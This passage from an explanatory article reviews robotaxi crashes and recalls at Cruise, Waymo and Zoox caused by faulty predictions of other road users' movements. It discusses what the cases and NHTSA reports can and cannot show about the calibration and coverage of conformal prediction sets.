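The second Cruise crash, in San Francisco on 23 March 2023, involved an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a joint. The bus pulled out of a stop in front of a Cruise car, and as it entered the lane, its rear section hid the front one. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it. When the bus slowed down, the car braked too late and rear-ended it. Claims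 Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

A bus leaving a stop is ordinary city traffic, but the software had changed. Cruise traced the fault to a release from 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. A new predictor can make different errors in the same traffic, so a threshold calibrated on the old version's errors loses its guarantee. Developers can recalibrate without new driving by running the new version on stored recordings. But a fault this rare would hardly change average coverage, so recalibration alone would probably not have revealed it.

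### A pickup truck towed backwards

In the Phoenix crashes of 11 December 2023, a tow truck was driving straight in a center turn lane, and the pickup it was towing stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with the car's front left corner. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

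Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) gives the cause as a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. According to the recall report, the pickup faced backwards and its front wheels, which were therefore at the rear, were turned to one side, so it stayed at an angle and didn't follow in the tow truck's tracks. A predictor that had learned that vehicles move in the direction they point could easily fail here, but Waymo did not disclose which path its software had predicted.

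Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare. If they are as rare on the road as in the calibration data, the crashes don't show a distribution shift and would be among the misses that a 90% or even a 99.9% coverage target permits. If they have become more common, reweighting the calibration data would help little without recorded examples of them.

The second crash also shows that prediction errors can be correlated across a fleet, since both cars ran the same software and met the same pickup. Adaptive conformal inference would probably not have protected the second car. The first car's misses would not have changed the second car's prediction sets, and even if the two cars had shared a working level, several minutes of hits in ordinary traffic would have brought it back up.

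### A car that crept forward and stopped

On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi predicted the other car would drive on, so it slowed down and steered to the right, but the car stopped to give way. Nobody was injured.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the defect as an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car edging out of a driveway would continue into the robotaxi's lane. One confident forecast that turns out wrong doesn't establish that the predictor was poorly calibrated. To test for overconfidence, Zoox would have to collect many cases in which the predictor was equally sure that a creeping car would proceed, and count how many of those cars stopped.

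Using simulation and analysis, Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. It did not explain why, but braking distance is a plausible reason. A vehicle that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 20 metres to stop from 40 mph and only 8 metres from 25 mph. At lower speeds, the robotaxi has more room to replan once it sees that the other car has stopped.

The other driver's reaction to the robotaxi does not by itself make the crash an example of policy-induced shift. A reaction changes the distribution of errors only if it differs from the reactions in the calibration data. Drivers leaving a driveway normally give way to passing traffic, and Zoox did not report that its vehicle had started driving differently.

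An earlier Zoox recall involved unnecessary braking. In April 2024, a motorcyclist riding between lanes in San Francisco came up quickly behind a Zoox test car. Zoox reported that the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked too hard, and the motorcyclist hit the car from behind. Four days earlier in Las Vegas, another motorcyclist had hit a Zoox car that braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it.

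NHTSA investigated 258 vehicles and concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that the cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox at first argued that neither of the two problems involved was a defect, because the situations were unlikely and the consequences minor. The crashes are a reason not to assume that larger prediction sets are safer. A larger set around a cyclist or an approaching motorcycle may keep the vehicle further away, but it can also trigger braking that the driver behind does not expect.

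### A new prediction method and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses sometimes drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop arms were still out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the problem began with a 20 August software release that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the change, a car could infer that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and move out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

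A coverage test on predicted positions could have missed this fault, because a stationary bus can remain inside its disc even if the software misjudges whether the driver intends to move. The mistake caused trouble because a planning rule required the car to make way for priority vehicles. Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus takes precedence over that rule.

It is unclear how well the repair worked. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is also investigating school-bus incidents in Austin from January 2026 and has not yet determined their cause. In response to the NHTSA inquiry, Waymo said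 it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

A later Waymo recall also involved someone who disappeared from the car's view. In May 2026, a Waymo car stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Other traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction (AutoSpies, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*). The recall covered 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), and Waymo finished the update on 6 November (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). While the software in the Cruise crash drew the wrong conclusion about a hidden part of a bus, Waymo's apparently stopped acting on the officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight,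 which is not clearly a prediction error.

Other recalls from 2026 concern the surroundings rather than the movements of road users. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that slowed for flooded lanes but did not stop, and Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a failure to detect heavy smoke. Even perfectly calibrated prediction sets do not protect against such faults.

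### What the updates changed

The companies fixed their software quickly but disclosed little about how. In this table, repair time runs from the first known event to the end of the fleet-wide update.

| Case | Vehicles recalled | Repair time | What the company disclosed about the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, speeding car (2022) | 80 | 33 days | Better predictions in similar conditions, among others |
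| Cruise, articulated bus (2023) | 300 | 2 days | The problem would not recur |
| Waymo, towed pickup (2023) | 444 | 32 days | The update addressed the problem |
| Zoox, creeping car (2025) | 270 | 9 days | The update addressed the problem |
| Waymo, school buses (2025) | 3,067 | 56 days | Staying stopped takes priority over making way |

The number of vehicles recalled is the number that ran the affected software, so it doesn't measure how often the software failed. The towed-pickup recall covered 444 vehicles, but only two of them had hit anything.

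Some companies also restricted where or how their cars drove until the repair was ready. Cruise switched off left turns across oncoming traffic and reduced its service area. Zoox paused all driverless operations, then resumed them after two days in areas with speed limits below 40 mph. It tested the new software in simulation and on cars with safety drivers before releasing it everywhere. To set this kind of restriction, a company only needs to know the conditions in which the fault occurs, without estimating how much errors have grown.

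Cruise determined that its updated software would have avoided the 2022 crash. This check is necessary, but it is a weak test of the new predictor because engineers already knew about the crash when they wrote the update. A stronger test would use other encounters with speeding cars in turning lanes, excluding any that engineers used to develop the update.

These recall reports describe checks on a repair, not checks before a company starts service in a new city, so they don't show whether the companies look for the increase in error that researchers have measured between cities, or how large an increase they would accept.

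### What companies must report from service

NHTSA's *Standing General Order* requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Cruise reported the bus crash the next day, and Zoox reported the Las Vegas crash after five days. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report on a Waymo crash in Austin in May 2026, which Waymo had to report because a vehicle was towed away. It gives the speed, weather, type of road, damage and injuries, and confirms that the automated system was driving. It does not include the path the software had predicted for the other car.

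The report probably concerns the crash at the police-controlled intersection, although the exact date is blacked out. Waymo wrote that its car stopped, waited for cross traffic to clear and then drove into the intersection, where it was hit by a car that an officer had waved through. Waymo did not mention in the report that its car had lost sight of an officer. If the two accounts describe the same crash, the explanation most useful to a developer became public only with the recall six months later.

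Crash reports also leave out some relevant events. One of the four collisions in NHTSA's investigation of Zoox was not reportable under the order. The school-bus problem caused no collisions, and Waymo's own monitoring identified the first known case. In October 2025, Waymo engineers found the fault while analysing why its cars were passing stopped school buses more often. Because they tracked how often the cars did this, much as some of the detectors described earlier track prediction errors, they could notice the change before anyone was hurt.

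### Why crashes don't reveal coverage

None of the five recall reports in the table mentions prediction sets, coverage or conformal calibration, so they don't show whether the software used calibrated sets or whether the true path lay outside one. Even if it did, one such miss would provide almost no information about coverage. A vehicle that makes ten forecasts a second for one road user makes 36,000 an hour, and a 90% coverage target allows 3,600 of them to miss. Nearly all misses are harmless because the road user is far away or moving clear of the vehicle's path.

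For the same reason, a good safety record doesn't show that coverage is on target. If coverage fell from 90% to 80%, the number of misses would double, but crashes might not increase noticeably if the vehicle kept replanning or the extra misses involved distant cars.

Estimating a rate also requires knowing how often similar situations ended without incident. Cruise's 2022 report is unusual in giving a count, with one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. If the turns were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the incident rate would run from about one in 4.9 million turns to one in 22,000. But this rate covers all such turns, including those with no speeding car nearby. The incident count also leaves out turns in which the software made the same wrong prediction and nothing happened.

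Estimating coverage in this situation would require counting how many oncoming cars in turning lanes went straight on, and how many of those left their prediction sets. Waymo described the chance of meeting a vehicle towed like the Phoenix pickup as exceptionally low but gave no number. Even 100 independent encounters of that kind would give only a rough estimate of coverage, and a fleet might need years to collect them.
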